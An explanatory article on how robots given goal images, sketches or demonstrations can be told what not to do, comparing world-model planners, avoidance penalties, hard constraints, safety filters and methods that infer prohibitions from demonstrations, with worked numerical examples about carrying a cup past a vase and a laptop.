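# How to tell a robot what not to do when its goal is given as an image, sketch or demonstration

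## What goal images, sketches and demonstrations leave unsaid

Visual goal specification means giving a robot its task as an image, a drawing or a demonstration instead of a sentence or a set of coordinates. This is useful because many tasks are easier to show than to describe. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of laying a table. A sentence that names the utensils, the napkin and the plate leaves their arrangement open, and a person who cares about the arrangement has to specify distances in centimetres. A photograph of the finished table shows the arrangement, but it contains very little about prohibitions, meaning things that must not happen while the robot lays the table.

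For example, a robot might have to move a full cup of tea from the left end of a kitchen table to the right, past an open laptop and a top-heavy vase of flowers filled to the brim. A person would carry the cup around both, upright and at a moderate pace. The robot needs to follow the same rules, but the person would struggle to list them.

### What each format fixes

A goal image shows how the scene should look at the end, for example with the cup on the right and the vase and laptop where they were. It can be a photograph or a generated picture. According to *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), SuSIE edits the robot's current camera view into a target, and DALL-E-Bot generates a picture of the goal arrangement. Both kinds of image specify only the end state. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) explicitly defines a standard task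 for household robots in this way. The robot must bring a room from a starting state to an acceptable goal state, and the definition does not specify the states in between. A robot that put the vase on the floor, slid the cup across and then put the vase back would satisfy it.

Sketches come in two kinds. Sundaresan and colleagues use drawings of the finished scene, which specify an end state as a photograph does, but in less detail. A trajectory sketch is a line over the robot's camera view that shows the route its gripper should take. Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, trained a robot to follow such lines, in which colour shows progress through time and small circles mark where the gripper should close or open. On seven skills absent from the training data, the robot succeeded in 67% of attempts when the line also encoded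 height, 50% when it did not, and 26% when it had a goal image instead.

A sketched line that bends around a vase only partly tells the robot to avoid the vase. The line traces the centre of the gripper, so the elbow or forearm could still knock the vase over. It also doesn't show the angle at which to hold a cup. Without height information, a line that crosses a laptop in the image could pass above the laptop or behind it. The robot also treats the line as rough guidance, and the drawing doesn't show that the bend around the vase is essential while a later wobble comes from an unsteady hand.

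A demonstration contains far more information than a goal image or sketch. A person steers the arm, or does the job in front of a camera, and the robot gets one complete and acceptable way of doing it. But the robot isn't told which features made it acceptable. *Masked IRL* (2025) notes that the same demonstration can be explained by many different reward functions, the numerical scores from which a robot works out which behaviour is better. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the demonstrator concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. Existing methods take that variation as evidence that the distance doesn't matter, but it may have varied only because the person was paying attention to the cup.

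### The ending and the way there

A task unfolds as a sequence of states, s(0), s(1), …, s(T), where each state records everything relevant about the robot and the room at one instant. A goal applies only to the final state, s(T), which must belong to the set of acceptable endings, while a prohibition applies to every state. For every t from 0 to T, s(t) must stay outside the failure set, which contains all the states that count as violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probabilistic version of this condition, in which the trajectory must remain in a safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. This is demanding because the probability covers the whole run. A 1% chance of hitting the vase at each of a hundred independent steps gives a 63% chance of hitting it at least once.

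*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot can reach a final state that looks safe through an unsafe sequence of steps. In one simulated task, the robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be stained. If it puts the apple down first and wipes the plate afterwards, the final state looks perfectly clean. The benchmark therefore checks safety conditions before and after particular risky steps, across 161 household scenarios. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the vision-language models tested as planners, completed 66.5% of the tasks, but only 27.3% while also meeting every safety condition. A final photograph would have revealed some of these failures, such as a stove left burning, because three quarters of the benchmark's risks call for a remedy after the risky step. The other quarter, including the stained plate, call for a precaution before it.

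Formal languages can express both a goal and what to avoid on the way to it. A specification in *SpecRLBench* (2026) requires a simulated robot to reach a magenta region while avoiding green and yellow ones, then to reach a blue region while still avoiding green. The notation has symbols for "not" and "until", which have no obvious counterparts in a photograph.

### Regions, objects, outcomes and manner

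Some prohibitions concern a region, such as the rule that a cup must not pass over a laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that enforces this rule on a real robot arm. They point out that such unsafe regions are not necessarily visible. The air above a laptop looks like any other air, and whether it is off limits depends on the load. Their robot may carry a dry sponge over the laptop but not a cup of water. A picture of the table taken afterwards would not show whether the cup had passed over the laptop.

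Some constraints concern an object, such as "do not touch the vase", and "touch" needs a detailed definition. The labelling instructions in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) use the example of a wine bottle that a robot must avoid. They count it as a failure if the arm touches the bottle, if the robot pushes something else into it, or if the bottle tilts at all, topples or spills. A single frame showing any of these makes the whole clip a failure, even if the robot moves away afterwards.

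A prohibition on an outcome, such as "nothing spilt", doesn't specify a place or object to avoid. The robot could break it by tipping the cup, jolting it, or knocking the vase over. A goal image can partly convey this prohibition, because a puddle would show up in the final scene. But it doesn't rule out spilling something and then mopping it up, and the spill may have ruined the laptop by then.

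The last kind of prohibition is about manner, such as "do not hurry" or "do not tilt the cup". *Semantic constraints to represent common sense required in household actions* (2021) also uses a cup of water as its example, and describes such rules as hidden human intentions. A still image does not show speed. The failure set can cover manner only if the description of a state includes velocities and angles as well as positions.

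The four kinds overlap, mostly because people use the other three as stand-ins for outcomes. A tilted cup matters only because it might spill, but "keep it level and away from the laptop" is easier to check at each moment than "don't cause a spill", which requires a prediction. However, a stand-in can forbid harmless things. For example, a ban on the space above the laptop would also stop the robot from carrying the sponge over it.

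### Penalties and limits

One way to include a prohibition in a robot's planning is as an avoidance cost, a penalty for being near something. The planner minimises route length plus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight that somebody has to choose. Suppose the direct route past a vase is 40 cm long and carries a penalty of 10, while the detour is 60 cm long and carries none. With λ = 1, the direct route totals 50, so the robot takes it. With λ = 3, it totals 70, so the robot takes the detour. If someone then sets down a fruit bowl that lengthens the detour to 80 cm, the robot goes back to the direct route, although nobody's wishes about the vase have changed.

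A hard constraint is a condition the robot must meet even when breaking it would bring it closer to its goal. For example, the planner might choose the shortest route that stays at least 5 cm from the vase. If no such route exists, the robot doesn't move the cup.

Choosing λ is harder than the example suggests. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over penalties in deep learning, holds that a coefficient has no meaning on its own. It only sets how much of one quantity to trade for another, and the two may have different units. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained on a simulated task called Ant-Circle with a penalty weight of 1 collected reward but massively violated the constraint, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

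*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they need accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. Penalties suit preferences and mistakes the robot can recover from. Probabilistic constraints fall between the two, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks them as the middle of three safety levels.

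The system of Brunke and colleagues enforces a hard constraint. It is a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead into the failure set. The filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep a robot that starts outside the forbidden region above the laptop from entering it. But the guarantee applies to the region the software computes from camera data, so if that data puts the laptop in the wrong place, the robot will avoid the wrong region.

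### What an unchanged vase means

How a robot treats the parts of a picture that don't change depends on its software, and three terms recur in describing it. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe if it takes given actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the predictions must be useful for acting, so generating plausible video is not enough to qualify. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces from an image, so that software can compare two images by the distance between their lists. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, the planner scores each plan only on the last embedding that the world model predicts for it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Most take only those inputs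 and readings of the robot's own position, according to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but a recent one called π0.7 also accepts images of intermediate goals.

If a goal image shows a vase in its original place, the user may want the robot to protect the vase, or may allow the robot to move it and put it back. The vase may also be in the image only because it was on the table when somebody took the picture. The image is the same in all three cases.

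Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot may treat anything its goal leaves out as unimportant. If its reward covers only moving a box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path when that is the quickest way. They argued that a designer who writes "perform task X" usually means X "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and that nobody can list in advance everything the robot should not disturb. They suspected a link to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that a full description of an action has to include everything that stays the same.

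Batra and colleagues noted early on that a goal image may be underspecified, because objects outside the view could end up anywhere and because a picture is a poor way to ask for one object to be placed inside another. They also argued that a robot should not count as successful if it puts the target objects in place but makes a mess of everything else, so they added a "do no harm" test that a robot must pass to score above zero. In its simplest form, the test compares the starting and final positions of every object that is not part of the task. Because it checks only the ending, a robot that puts a vase on the floor and later returns it would pass. The paper also mentions stricter versions that measure the forces on objects along the way. In every version, the task designer writes the test separately from the goal image.

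Gu and colleagues make the reverse complaint, that goal images are over-specified because they define an entire configuration, including the background. Both complaints are right, because a goal image fixes the visible details of the final state but leaves open whatever is out of view or happens earlier. When Sundaresan and colleagues compared robots at knocking an object over, the robot given a goal image retried excessively in 40% of attempts, compared with 13% for the robot given a sketch and none for the robot given a verbal instruction. They blame the first robot's attention to pixel-level detail and report that such retrying can knock objects off the table, so trying to match the image more exactly can itself cause harm.

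An accidental detail can even outweigh the task. Someone who photographs a cup at the end of a table doesn't mean to specify where the robot's arm should rest, but a planner that compares embeddings may penalize a misplaced arm more than a misplaced cup. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on nine simulated tasks. The penalty for shifting only the robot's hand by 5 cm was 2.6 to 14 times as large as the penalty for leaving only the object off target.

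A general rule that whatever looks unchanged should stay unchanged can make a robot do damage. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested this rule in a small simulated room with a toy train running on a track. The robot was penalised for any departure from the initial scene, so it broke the train at once, which kept it in the same place. The paper's own method infers what the person who used the room before must have wanted for it to look as it does. An intact vase beside that person's usual path suggests that they took care to avoid it, so the robot avoids it too. But when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, its being intact gave no evidence that they cared about it, and the robot walked straight over it. These were toy worlds with hand-written features and known physics, but on a real table too, an intact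 vase is evidence of a prohibition only if someone had an occasion to break it.

A goal image of the kitchen table shows only how the table should end up, so a robot can match it either by keeping well clear of the vase or by pushing the vase around and putting it back. The instruction not to disturb the vase has to come from another source, such as a person's mark on a map, a penalty in the planner, a second image, a sentence or a pattern in past demonstrations.

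## A planner that has only a goal image

Some robots use a world model to search for movements that would make the camera view match a goal image. Such a planner scores its options with one short formula, so it is easy to check whether a prohibition would fit into it. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner of this kind, tested on simulated tasks such as mazes and block-pushing. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a similar planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, which moves real robot arms.

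### From a picture to a movement

DINO-WM first encodes the current camera view and the goal image with DINOv2, an existing general-purpose image network that Zhou and colleagues left unchanged. DINOv2 divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and produces 384 numbers for each patch. These numbers form the image's embedding.

The planner then looks for a good sequence of actions with the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. It draws a batch of random action sequences, and for each one the world model predicts the embedding after the first action, then after the second, and so on to the last step, T. The cost of a sequence is

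C = ‖ẑ(T) − z(g)‖²

where ẑ(T) is the predicted embedding at the last step and z(g) is the embedding of the goal image. The planner keeps the few sequences with the lowest cost, centres its next batch on them and draws again. After a set number of rounds the robot carries out the first few actions of the result, takes a new picture and starts over. One search with 100 samples and ten rounds took 53 seconds.

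In a task where the agent has to go through a door into another room, DINO-WM succeeded in 96% of attempts when it replanned and in 74% when it carried out its first plan without looking again.

V-JEPA 2-AC runs the same loop with a different encoder and a world model that learned from about 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. Its objective is

E = ‖P(a(1), …, a(T); s, z) − z(g)‖₁

Here P is the embedding the model predicts after the actions a(1) to a(T), starting from the arm's position s and the current embedding z. The small 1 means the planner adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. In the reported comparison, the planner drew 800 samples per round, planned only one action ahead and took 16 seconds per action. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

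### No term for a prohibition

Both formulas depend on the current state, the candidate actions and the goal image. The vase affects them only through the patches that show it, which have the same weight as patches showing bare table. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) says of a planner from the same family that "nothing but the latent distance decides the ranking", where latent distance means the distance between embeddings.

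The user can change only the goal image, and that doesn't help much. Suppose someone draws a red ring around the vase in the goal image to mean "keep away". No arm movement can make a red ring appear on the table, so the ring adds roughly the same amount to every plan's distance from the goal image and leaves their ranking unchanged.

V-JEPA 2-AC limits each action it samples to about 13 cm of hand movement, because its training data contained few larger movements and it predicts them poorly. The limit is the same whether the table is empty or full of glass. Robots that drive toward a photographed place have the same problem. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) lists among its limitations that a cost based only on closeness to the goal does not model other agents.

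### The cup and the vase in numbers

Suppose the planner is comparing two ways of carrying the cup across the kitchen table. The direct plan brushes the vase, which rocks and settles, and ends at a distance of 0.10 from the goal image. The detour avoids the vase but is longer, so it runs out of steps with the cup slightly short of its place, at a distance of 0.12. The planner takes the direct plan, even though the difference is tiny, because it compares only the distance to the goal image.

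These distances are invented, but their size is realistic. In a block-pushing example from *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DINO-WM's cost for a known working solution was 0.091.

The result can change if the vase falls over and stays down, because a fallen vase looks different from the upright one in the goal image. How much this adds to the cost depends on how the planner combines the patches. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) averages the cost over 256 patches. If the fallen vase and the spilt water change 12 of those patches by an average squared difference of 1, they add 12/256, or about 0.047. This raises the direct plan's cost to 0.147, so the planner now chooses the detour. A goal image therefore does discourage lasting, visible damage to some extent, even if nobody thought about the vase.

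The goal distance acts here like an avoidance penalty whose weight nobody chose, and the protection it gives is weak. If the vase stays up and only a little water spills, changing two patches, the direct plan's distance is 0.108 and the planner chooses it again. The two plans tie at about five changed patches, or 2% of the picture. As with any penalty, a longer detour can also make the planner choose the direct plan. If the detour ended at 0.15, the planner would knock the vase over, at 0.147.

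### Damage that the distance misses

This protection does not cover small damage. It also has the limits of any goal image, since damage out of view and events that leave no trace at the end, such as a vase rocking, add nothing to the final distance.

Even a visible change may add less to the distance between embeddings than its area suggests. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that an embedding can contain an object's position and orientation accurately while these barely affect that distance. (JEPA models, which include V-JEPA 2-AC, predict embeddings instead of pixels.) A vase that has moved 5 cm might therefore add almost nothing to it. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) notes that planners measure the distance partly along directions irrelevant to reaching the goal, and differences along those directions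 could easily exceed 0.02.

A more basic difficulty is that the planner scores a prediction. If the world model wrongly predicts that the vase will stay upright, the damage doesn't affect the score until it has happened. Jia and colleagues measured this effect on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. When they applied the cost function to the frames that the simulator actually reached, it gave a successful attempt a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions of the same frames, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance. In one case the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

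Searching through more plans can make this worse. Jia and colleagues explain that when prediction errors are large, the best-scoring of many candidates tends to be the one the model overrates most. They didn't test for damage to objects outside the task, but the same logic should apply. Among thousands of sampled plans that hit the vase, the search will favour those where the model fails to predict the fall.

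The planner also can't choose a detour it never samples. On the block-pushing task, DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 development problems. In 17 of those failures, its own cost function rated the known solution better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the scoring worked but the search had missed the solution. The search could miss a route around a vase in the same way, particularly if its early rounds settle on direct routes.

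### Scoring the steps on the way

One remedy is to score every predicted step instead of only the last. Some planners already do this, for other reasons. According to *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), DINO-WM's released gradient-based planner, an alternative to the sampling search, adds up the goal distance over several steps. Each step counts twice as much as the one before it on the two-room task, and half as much on block-pushing. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that scoring only the end of a long plan can be misleading, because the robot carries out just the first part before it replans. Scoring the intermediate steps fixed much of the problem.

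Those changes help robots reach their goals but do much less to protect the vase, because each step is still compared with the goal image. Suppose the direct plan has five steps, at distances 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 1.50. If the vase rocks during the third step and adds 0.03, the total is 1.53. The detour approaches the goal more slowly, at 0.50, 0.48, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.12, for a total of 1.75. The score now includes the rocking, but the detour is further behind than before. Knocking the vase over at the third step adds 0.047 three times, for a total of 1.64, which still beats the detour, though it would lose if only the last step were scored.

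To protect the vase, an intermediate score needs a different reference. For example, the planner could compare the patches around the vase with how they look now, and do so at every step. Someone would have to choose the patches and a weight, and the arm would also change those patches whenever it passed harmlessly in front of the vase.

V-JEPA 2-AC is unusual because it plans only one action ahead, so it compares the predicted result of every step with the goal image. A rocking vase would therefore affect the score at the moment it rocked. But the planner takes whichever step brings the picture closest to the goal, and a detour often begins with a step that doesn't bring it closer. *V-JEPA 2* gives this as a reason why tasks such as picking up and placing an object need long-horizon planning when there are no intermediate images.

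### Goal images in clutter

There is some evidence on how goal images work when other objects are around, but it comes from a robot that doesn't search. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 550 human demonstrations of pushing blocks around a table. The network takes the type of push and two points that the user clicks on the camera image, which might mark the block to move and where it should go. For comparison, they also trained a version that takes a goal image.

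With three objects on the table, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts when given clicked points and 40% when given a goal image, both at moving a block to a target and at pushing two blocks together. Bui and colleagues suggest that the goal images were at fault. A person made each one by doing the task by hand and photographing the outcome, and in a crowded scene it is easy to nudge a neighbouring block by accident. The photograph then shows the neighbour in its new place, and the robot may focus on that shift instead of the main task.

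This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each figure comes from ten attempts, so a difference of seven successes against four could well be chance. Even with a single block on the table, the success rate for moving it was lower with a goal image, at 60% against 85%, so clutter can't explain the whole gap. The scoring also didn't cover what happened to neighbouring objects, because a human judge decided only whether the task had succeeded.

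If the explanation is right, though, accidental changes in the goal image also become part of the goal. If a person moves the cup by hand to produce the image and bumps the vase 3 cm to the left, the robot's goal now includes moving the vase 3 cm to the left.

### Routes around the hazard

A user can work around some of this by supplying more images. To pick up and place an object, V-JEPA 2-AC receives three images in turn, showing the hand grasping the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner works toward them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. A user could steer the cup around the vase the same way, with one image of the cup at the near edge of the table and another of it past the vase.

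Each extra image specifies the scene at one more moment, but the robot can still move freely between them. Ten steps of up to 13 cm allow up to 130 cm of hand movement, which is plenty to reach a vase. The images also have to show the arm in positions it can reach, and somebody has to take or generate a new set whenever the vase moves.

A different approach tests for overlap in the image itself. Ramaiah's doctoral thesis, *Motion Planning on Visual Manifolds* (2018), starts with many pictures of a robot in random poses. It links each picture to the ones that look most like it, forming a network in which a path is a movement from one pose to another. To avoid an obstacle, the planner deletes every picture in which the robot's shape overlaps the obstacle's, then looks for the shortest path through the remaining pictures.

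This is a hard constraint, and it requires no words, coordinates or model of the robot's joints. It also covers the whole visible arm, including the elbow, which a sketched gripper path leaves out. One camera isn't enough for a robot that moves in three dimensions, because an arm well in front of the vase will overlap it in the picture. Ramaiah therefore uses several cameras and keeps a pose if at least one view shows a gap between robot and obstacle, since two things in the same place would overlap in every view.

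Ramaiah calls the resulting paths "almost" free of obstacles. Two neighbouring poses can both be clear while the movement between them is not, so that movement needs a separate check. The method would also let a cup pass 30 cm above the laptop, because a side camera will see a gap between them and the pose counts as free. To forbid this, someone would have to mark the space above the laptop as an obstacle in every view and include the cup in the pictures of the robot.

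### Planners that add an avoidance term

Adding a term to the goal distance is technically easy. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) adds a penalty for being near embeddings the robot has already visited, to get robots out of dead ends. In three examples, a stuck robot's position went from among the best-scoring tenth or so of states to among the worst-scoring 5%. In principle, the same penalty could push a robot away from an embedding of a broken vase. AnySafe, a safety filter built on a DINO-WM model, uses a photograph of the forbidden outcome.

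Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, measured how often robots break rules on the way to a goal image. They set up forbidden zones in five simulated tasks and counted a violation whenever a robot entered one or pushed into an obstacle beyond a set tolerance. One of the planners they compared samples plans and picks the one it predicts will end closest to the goal.

The paper's own method adds a small network that estimates risk from the world model's predictions of the intermediate steps. If the original plan passes this check, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the method searches for the most similar plan that passes.

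| Simulated task | Final distance only: reached goal | Final distance only: violation rate | With risk check: reached goal | With risk check: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms and a door | 91.7% | 24.8% | 89.0% | 2.3% |
| Two-jointed arm | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 37.8% |
| Unfamiliar mazes | 56.8% | 51.0% | 80.7% | 8.6% |
| Moving a cube | 98.6% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 89.1% | 15.2% | 84.6% | 15.4% |

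The most striking result is the arm's. It reached the goal in 81% of attempts, so it would look competent if judged only by the final image, but it did so without a violation in only 9.5%. The risk check helped a lot in navigation but did nothing for block-pushing, where the robot has to touch things and the check must separate wanted contact from unwanted. Avoiding a vase on a crowded table is probably more like block-pushing than like navigating a maze.

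Deng and colleagues also tested where the information about risk comes from. A risk network given only the current image couldn't rank plans, since every plan starts from the same image. Adding the planned actions barely helped. With the predicted intermediate embeddings, the network gave the riskier of two plans the higher risk score about 79% of the time. The world model's intermediate predictions therefore contain much of the information about risk, but the final-distance score ignores them.

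Deng and colleagues also found that the most similar safe plan is often to stop. Suppose the arm is moving toward the vase at speed 10. The squared change in velocity is 100 for stopping and 125 for sliding sideways at speed 5, so stopping counts as more similar. They added the squared change in speed to the measure, which brings the totals to 200 for stopping and 150 for sliding, so the arm goes around. In the mazes, this reduced needless stops from about 2.1 to 0.7 per attempt.

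In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty with a hard constraint in simulated parking. An attempt counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, for a truck with a trailer, jackknifed. They first added a clearance predictor to a world-model planner, with a large penalty for any plan predicted to hit something. Between 12.5% and 41.7% of attempts were still unsafe, depending on the task, because the predictor made mistakes and a penalty discourages bad plans without ruling them out.

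None of the 288 attempts by Kim and colleagues' full system, JEPA-Shield, was unsafe. One added network marks the unsafe areas in the current image, and another translates the world model's predictions into physical positions. The researchers measured the prediction errors on 1,000 recorded trajectories and set a safety margin wide enough to cover 95% of them. The planner accepts a movement only if the vehicle would avoid the unsafe areas at every position within that margin and could still brake to a stop. Without the margin, unsafe attempts reappeared in two of the three settings.

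With no violations in 288 attempts, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. The margin covers errors in predicted movement but not errors in the map of unsafe areas. JEPA-Shield also receives its destination as a position relative to the vehicle, not as a goal image. When Kim and colleagues gave DINO-WM goal images for the same parking tasks, it failed to park in all 192 attempts in the two plainer simulators.

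Both systems learned what to avoid from labels a simulator produced automatically. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) similarly lets a planner follow physical rules if someone supplies them. A simulator can label every collision with a wall, but its labels don't show that a vase matters to its owner.

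## Prohibitions inferred from demonstrations

If someone carries a cup of tea around a laptop every morning rather than over it, recordings of those mornings contain no example of the prohibited motion. A robot might still infer the prohibition if it could estimate what the person would have done without it. The way around is longer, so a person who takes it every day probably has a reason. Two papers, from 2018 and 2019, turned this idea into algorithms, and most later work builds on one or the other.

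### Cheaper routes that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume the robot knows the demonstrator's aim, such as keeping the route short, and how the demonstrator can move. For each demonstration, the algorithm looks for routes that would have served the aim better. Because the demonstrator is close to optimal, any better route they didn't take must break some rule the robot doesn't know.

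To find such routes, the algorithm uses hit-and-run sampling. It takes one cheaper route, shifts it by a random amount in a random direction, checks that the result is still possible and still cheaper than the demonstration, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell i an unknown value O(i), which is 1 if the cell is off limits and 0 if it isn't. The evidence supplies two kinds of condition:

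- along every demonstrated route, the values O(i) add up to 0;
- along every cheaper route that the demonstrator passed over, they add up to at least 1.

A solver then looks for values that meet all the conditions at once.

Suppose the direct route for a cup across the kitchen table crosses cells A, B and C, and the person goes around all three. The robot learns that at least one of them is off limits, or O(A) + O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1, which leaves seven possibilities. If the person carries the cup through A on another day and through C on a third, B must be the cell that is off limits. Chou and colleagues isolate a forbidden cell faster by changing a single point of a demonstrated route at a time. If the altered route is more efficient, the changed point must break the rule.

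The method was tested on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped region that demonstrators had to avoid. Before any demonstrations there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible regions. Four demonstrations cut this to 256 when the algorithm used only the cells they crossed, and to 3 when it also used the more efficient routes the demonstrators had not taken. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three, because every more efficient route through one of the two undecided cells also passes through another cell that could be the reason demonstrators avoided it.

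Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on what a robot can learn from safe demonstrations. To be certain that a cell is off limits, the robot needs a more efficient route through it on which it knows every other point is safe, so the cell has to lie within one step of safe ground. The method can therefore identify only an outer shell of the region, as thick as the longest step the system can take. A robot has to cross that shell to get inside, so missing the interior would do little harm if the shell were complete, but often it isn't. For example, a demonstrator who keeps close to a long straight edge is already on the shortest path, so there is no more efficient route for comparison.

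The same method works for prohibitions that don't concern a place. In a simulated hilly landscape, Chou and colleagues divided up the possible slopes instead of the possible positions, and recovered the exact slope limit from a single demonstrated route. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) also infers prohibitions from better routes that the demonstrator didn't take, as part of a system that turns language into robot control.

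### The prohibition that explains the most

The conditions above determine which prohibitions are possible but not which are likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by likelihood. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out somebody's reward function from their behaviour.) They assume that people usually choose good routes and sometimes choose worse ones, with probability

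P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where ξ is a route, R(ξ) is its reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A prohibition removes some routes from that sum. If those routes had a combined probability of p beforehand, Z shrinks to (1 − p)Z, and every remaining route becomes more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For n independent demonstrations, none of which breaks the prohibition, the likelihood therefore rises by a factor of

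(1/(1 − p))ⁿ

Suppose that without any rule, half of all trips with the cup would pass over the laptop, and that five recorded trips all go around it. A rule against passing over the laptop would make this record 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Now suppose that people would carry the cup along the windowsill only once in a hundred trips anyway. Five trips that avoid the windowsill are then almost no evidence of a rule against that route, because the rule would make them only (1/0.99)⁵ ≈ 1.05 times as likely. It would take 345 such trips to reach a factor of 32.

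So a prohibition can be inferred from demonstrations only if following it makes the task harder for the demonstrator. This is a serious gap, because many important prohibitions concern things that no sensible person would do. Nobody is tempted to rest a plastic bowl on a lit burner, so recordings of people cooking contain no detours that reveal the rule. A robot with a different body or planner may still put the bowl there.

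In Scobee and Sastry's simulation, demonstrators crossed a 9 by 9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the hidden rules prohibited diagonal moves up and to the left. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several of the other rules but missed this one, because somebody heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway.

On its own, the formula favours prohibiting too much. Each extra prohibition that no demonstration breaks raises p, so p is highest when everything the demonstrators didn't do is prohibited. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time. In each round, their algorithm calculates what share of the expected routes includes each state, action or feature. It then prohibits the one with the largest share among those that appear in no demonstration. It stops when another prohibition would barely improve the match between predicted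 and recorded behaviour. With a looser stopping rule, the algorithm added more false prohibitions, especially when it had few demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version with an explicit penalty on the size of the prohibited set, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight, as with the stopping rule.

The method was also tested on sixteen volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm treated the floor as a grid of one-foot squares. Its model of ordinary walking came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others.

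### Larger problems and real robot arms

A robot arm moves in too many dimensions for a list of cells. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that scores every combination of state and action from 0 (off limits) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated robot learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. Then an update to the network lowers the scores of what the robot did and raises the scores of what the demonstrator did. These changes cancel out where the two behave alike, so the score falls where the robot takes a short cut that the demonstrator never takes.

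Anwar and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots that find it easier to move backwards than forwards, with a hidden rule against going too far back. Both learned to perform as well as the demonstrator, but so did robots trained with a simpler method adapted from imitation learning. The researchers then applied the rules learned on the four-legged robot to two new robots, one point-shaped and one four-legged with two disabled legs. With Anwar and colleagues' rule, the new robots matched expert performance. With the rules from the simpler methods, they never broke the prohibition but earned less reward than robots trained without any rule, apparently because those rules prohibited far too much. A violation rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of a good rule unless the robot can still do its task.

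Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out a flaw in this kind of training. When the robot and the demonstrator pass through the same places, the two updates conflict, and the network may mark safe, demonstrated states as off limits. Their alternative uses positive-unlabelled learning, a technique for data in which only some examples are labelled. Every state in a demonstration is labelled as allowed. The states on a higher-reward route are left unlabelled, because some of them must be off limits but others may be allowed. The method marks an unlabelled state as off limits only if it is further than a set distance from the demonstrated states. It then trains a classifier on these labels, generates new routes and repeats the process.

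In one task, a robot arm learned not to move close to or over a group of cups, much like the rule about the laptop. The method also learned a rule about how to move, a speed limit below the arm's maximum. After 30 simulated demonstrations, the robot broke the limit in 3.47% of its steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' method. In a simulated test with tall cylinders, however, the method prohibited too much. The learned region covered 94.2% of the space that was really off limits, but it was about twice as large as it should have been, and only 47.6% of it was really off limits. The region's size depends on a distance threshold that the user sets by hand. At a threshold of zero, nearly everything the demonstrators didn't visit would be off limits.

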